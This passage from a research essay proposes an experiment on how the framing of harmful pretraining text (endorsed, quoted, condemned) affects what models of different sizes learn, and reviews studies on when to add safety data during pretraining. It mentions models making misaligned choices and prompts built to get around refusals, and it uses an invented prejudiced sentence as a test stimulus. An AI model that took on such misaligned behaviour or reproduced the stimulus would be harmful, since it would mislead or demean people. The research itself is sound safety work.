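Models learn to attribute beliefs late in pretraining, so condemnation might work better on a model once it can read well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. It introduced the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining* at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, and used only safe pages until then.

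With ordinary sampling, the models that started after 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers right after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe pages gave the most. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can use such data well. But when they used a decoding method that steers away from text the model associates with a harm warning, starting at the beginning worked best. An early start also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity.

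Other studies also disagree about timing. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments from the beginning was better for the model's values, while adding them near the end was enough to protect against prompts designed to get around refusals. Tice and colleagues changed their base models more by adding stories late than by spreading ten times as many throughout pretraining. After post-training, models given stories from the beginning made slightly fewer misaligned choices (13.2%) than models given stories at the very end (15.2%).

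These results are hard to interpret because starting later usually means training on less of the added text. Sam and colleagues point out that adding more of the text did not consistently make their models safer, so amount alone can't explain the pattern. When comparing frames, it is safest to spread the harmful text evenly through pretraining and put it in the same places for every model.

### The missing comparison

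None of these experiments presents models of several sizes with the same harmful sentences while varying the author's attitude toward the content. Graf and colleagues used a similar design, with three text formats and five model sizes, but the text recommended the same company in every format.

The missing experiment would train models on four versions of a corpus. Three versions would contain the same harmful sentences in different frames, and the fourth would omit those sentences. The frames should be equally long, as in this version of the Dunmarsh example.

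| Version | Words before "people from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job" |
|---|---|
| Endorsed | It is a fact, and a plain one, that |
| Quoted | The manager said this to the tribunal on Monday: |
| Condemned | It is a lie, and a cruel one, that |
| Omitted | (an unrelated sentence of the same total length) |

The real corpus would need many different wordings of each frame, so that the models don't just learn to respond to one fixed phrase. Half of the frames should come before the harmful sentence and half after it, to measure the effect of position.

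Every harmful sentence should also appear equally often in the three framed versions, because an effect of repetition can look like an effect of content. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) included a control for this, since it repeated a safety corpus of 219 million tokens to fill a budget of 500 million. On one set of harmful requests, its measure of lost safety was 11.8% after ordinary web text, 7.2% after the repeated corpus and 7.9% after a single pass through that corpus, so most of the benefit did not depend on repetition. An experiment on stance would not need this check if it matched repetition from the start.

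Tice and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with others from the corpus, which keeps the amount of training the same. For their own filtered model, Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in place but did not train the model to predict them. This keeps all other text in the same order, but the model still processes the harmful words. Replacement is cleaner here if the new sentences go exactly where the old ones were.

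The test prompts should contain none of the frames and should measure knowledge, reproduction and endorsement separately. The researchers should run them before and after post-training, because the stories of misaligned AI seemed harmful before post-training and helpful after it.

At least four model sizes are necessary to see a trend, but the smaller models would add little computation. Suppose the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, each smaller one has about a third as many as the next larger one, and every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Computation then grows with the square of the number of parameters, so each model needs about a tenth as much as the next larger one. Training all four takes only 11% more computation than training the largest alone.

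Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 hours for each of their models, which they trained on roughly 80 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size would take about 5,000 hours. Training models of four sizes on four versions of the corpus, with three repetitions of each combination, would take about 67,000 hours, or a little more than three of their original runs.

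### Reading the result

Let y be the share of harmful outputs, N the number of parameters, and s a variable that is 1 for endorsed text and 0 for condemned text. One can then fit

logit(y) = a + b·s + c·log N + d·s·log N

where logit(y) is the log-odds, log[y/(1 − y)]. The equation describes one line for each frame:

- condemned text: a + c·log N
- endorsed text: (a + b) + (c + d)·log N
- difference between them: b + d·log N

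A positive c means that uptake from condemned text grows with model size, provided that models trained without the harmful text don't show the same rise. If they do, one should subtract their slope from c before interpreting it. A positive d means that the stance gap, measured in log-odds, widens as models grow.

If larger models learn to discount what an author rejects, d should be positive and c negative. If they extract more from every frame, c should be positive and d near zero. Both can also be positive, as in the invented two-model example, where each would be about 0.9 if the large model had ten times as many parameters. Quoted text would need its own versions of b and d, which would show whether models treat it more like endorsement or condemnation.

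A gap can widen in percentage points without widening in log-odds. Suppose a small model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time after condemned text and 10% after endorsed text, while a large model does so 2% and 18% of the time. The gap grows from 9 to 16 points but stays at about 2.4 in log-odds, so d would be close to zero. A developer may still care more about the 16 points, so the researchers should report both measures.

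The equation also assumes a linear relationship with log N. If medium-sized models were the worst affected, as the results on negated questions suggested they might be, c could come out near zero and hide the pattern. Plotting each size separately would reveal it, and adding a term with the square of log N would describe it. Training more small models would help and take little compute, but they can't replace larger ones if the change appears only at larger sizes.

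The design above has only 24 models trained on endorsed or condemned text. The uncertainty in c and d should reflect the differences between those models, because one model's answers to thousands of questions aren't thousands of independent results.

### What else could change with size?

Prior knowledge can again be mistaken for uptake. If the harmful sentences explain how to make a real poison, a large model may answer better because it has learned more chemistry. Using invented towns and drugs avoids most of this problem. But models may treat made-up facts differently from claims that people often make and deny online, so a second set of sentences should use real claims. Testing the models trained without those sentences would then measure how well each size can answer from the rest of its training data.

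The amount of text is harder to separate from size. The regression needs another term for it, e·log D, where D is the number of training tokens. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, log D equals log 20 + log N, so the researchers can't estimate c and e separately. The fitted slope on log N would be c + e. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to train some models of the same size on different amounts of text.

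They would also have to choose whether to give every model the same share of harmful text, as Graf and colleagues did, or the same number of harmful sentences. A fixed share resembles what happens when a developer collects more of the web, while a fixed number is better for measuring how much a model learns from each sentence. Running both versions at two of the model sizes would show how much the choice matters.

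A larger model usually ends training with a lower prediction error, or loss. Its sensitivity to stance may come from predicting better, which a smaller model could also do with more training. Comparing models at the same loss would test this. But the larger model would reach that loss earlier, after seeing fewer harmful sentences, so the comparison should use counts of those sentences for each model. It would also exclude any effect that size has by lowering the loss.

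Small-scale trials can't settle these questions in advance, because the same data can help both small and large models even when their stance gaps differ.

Finally, a test that counts only complete successes can make a gradual change in the model look sudden. Suppose a harmful phrase has ten tokens, and a small model gives each correct token a probability of 0.50 after condemned text and 0.55 after endorsed text. Raising these to the tenth power gives the chance of producing the whole phrase, about 0.1% and 0.25%. If a larger model gives each token 0.80 and 0.85, the chances are about 11% and 20%. The gap between condemned and endorsed text has grown from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 9, although it is 5 points per token in both models. The researchers should therefore record the probability of each harmful token as well as how often the model writes the whole phrase.
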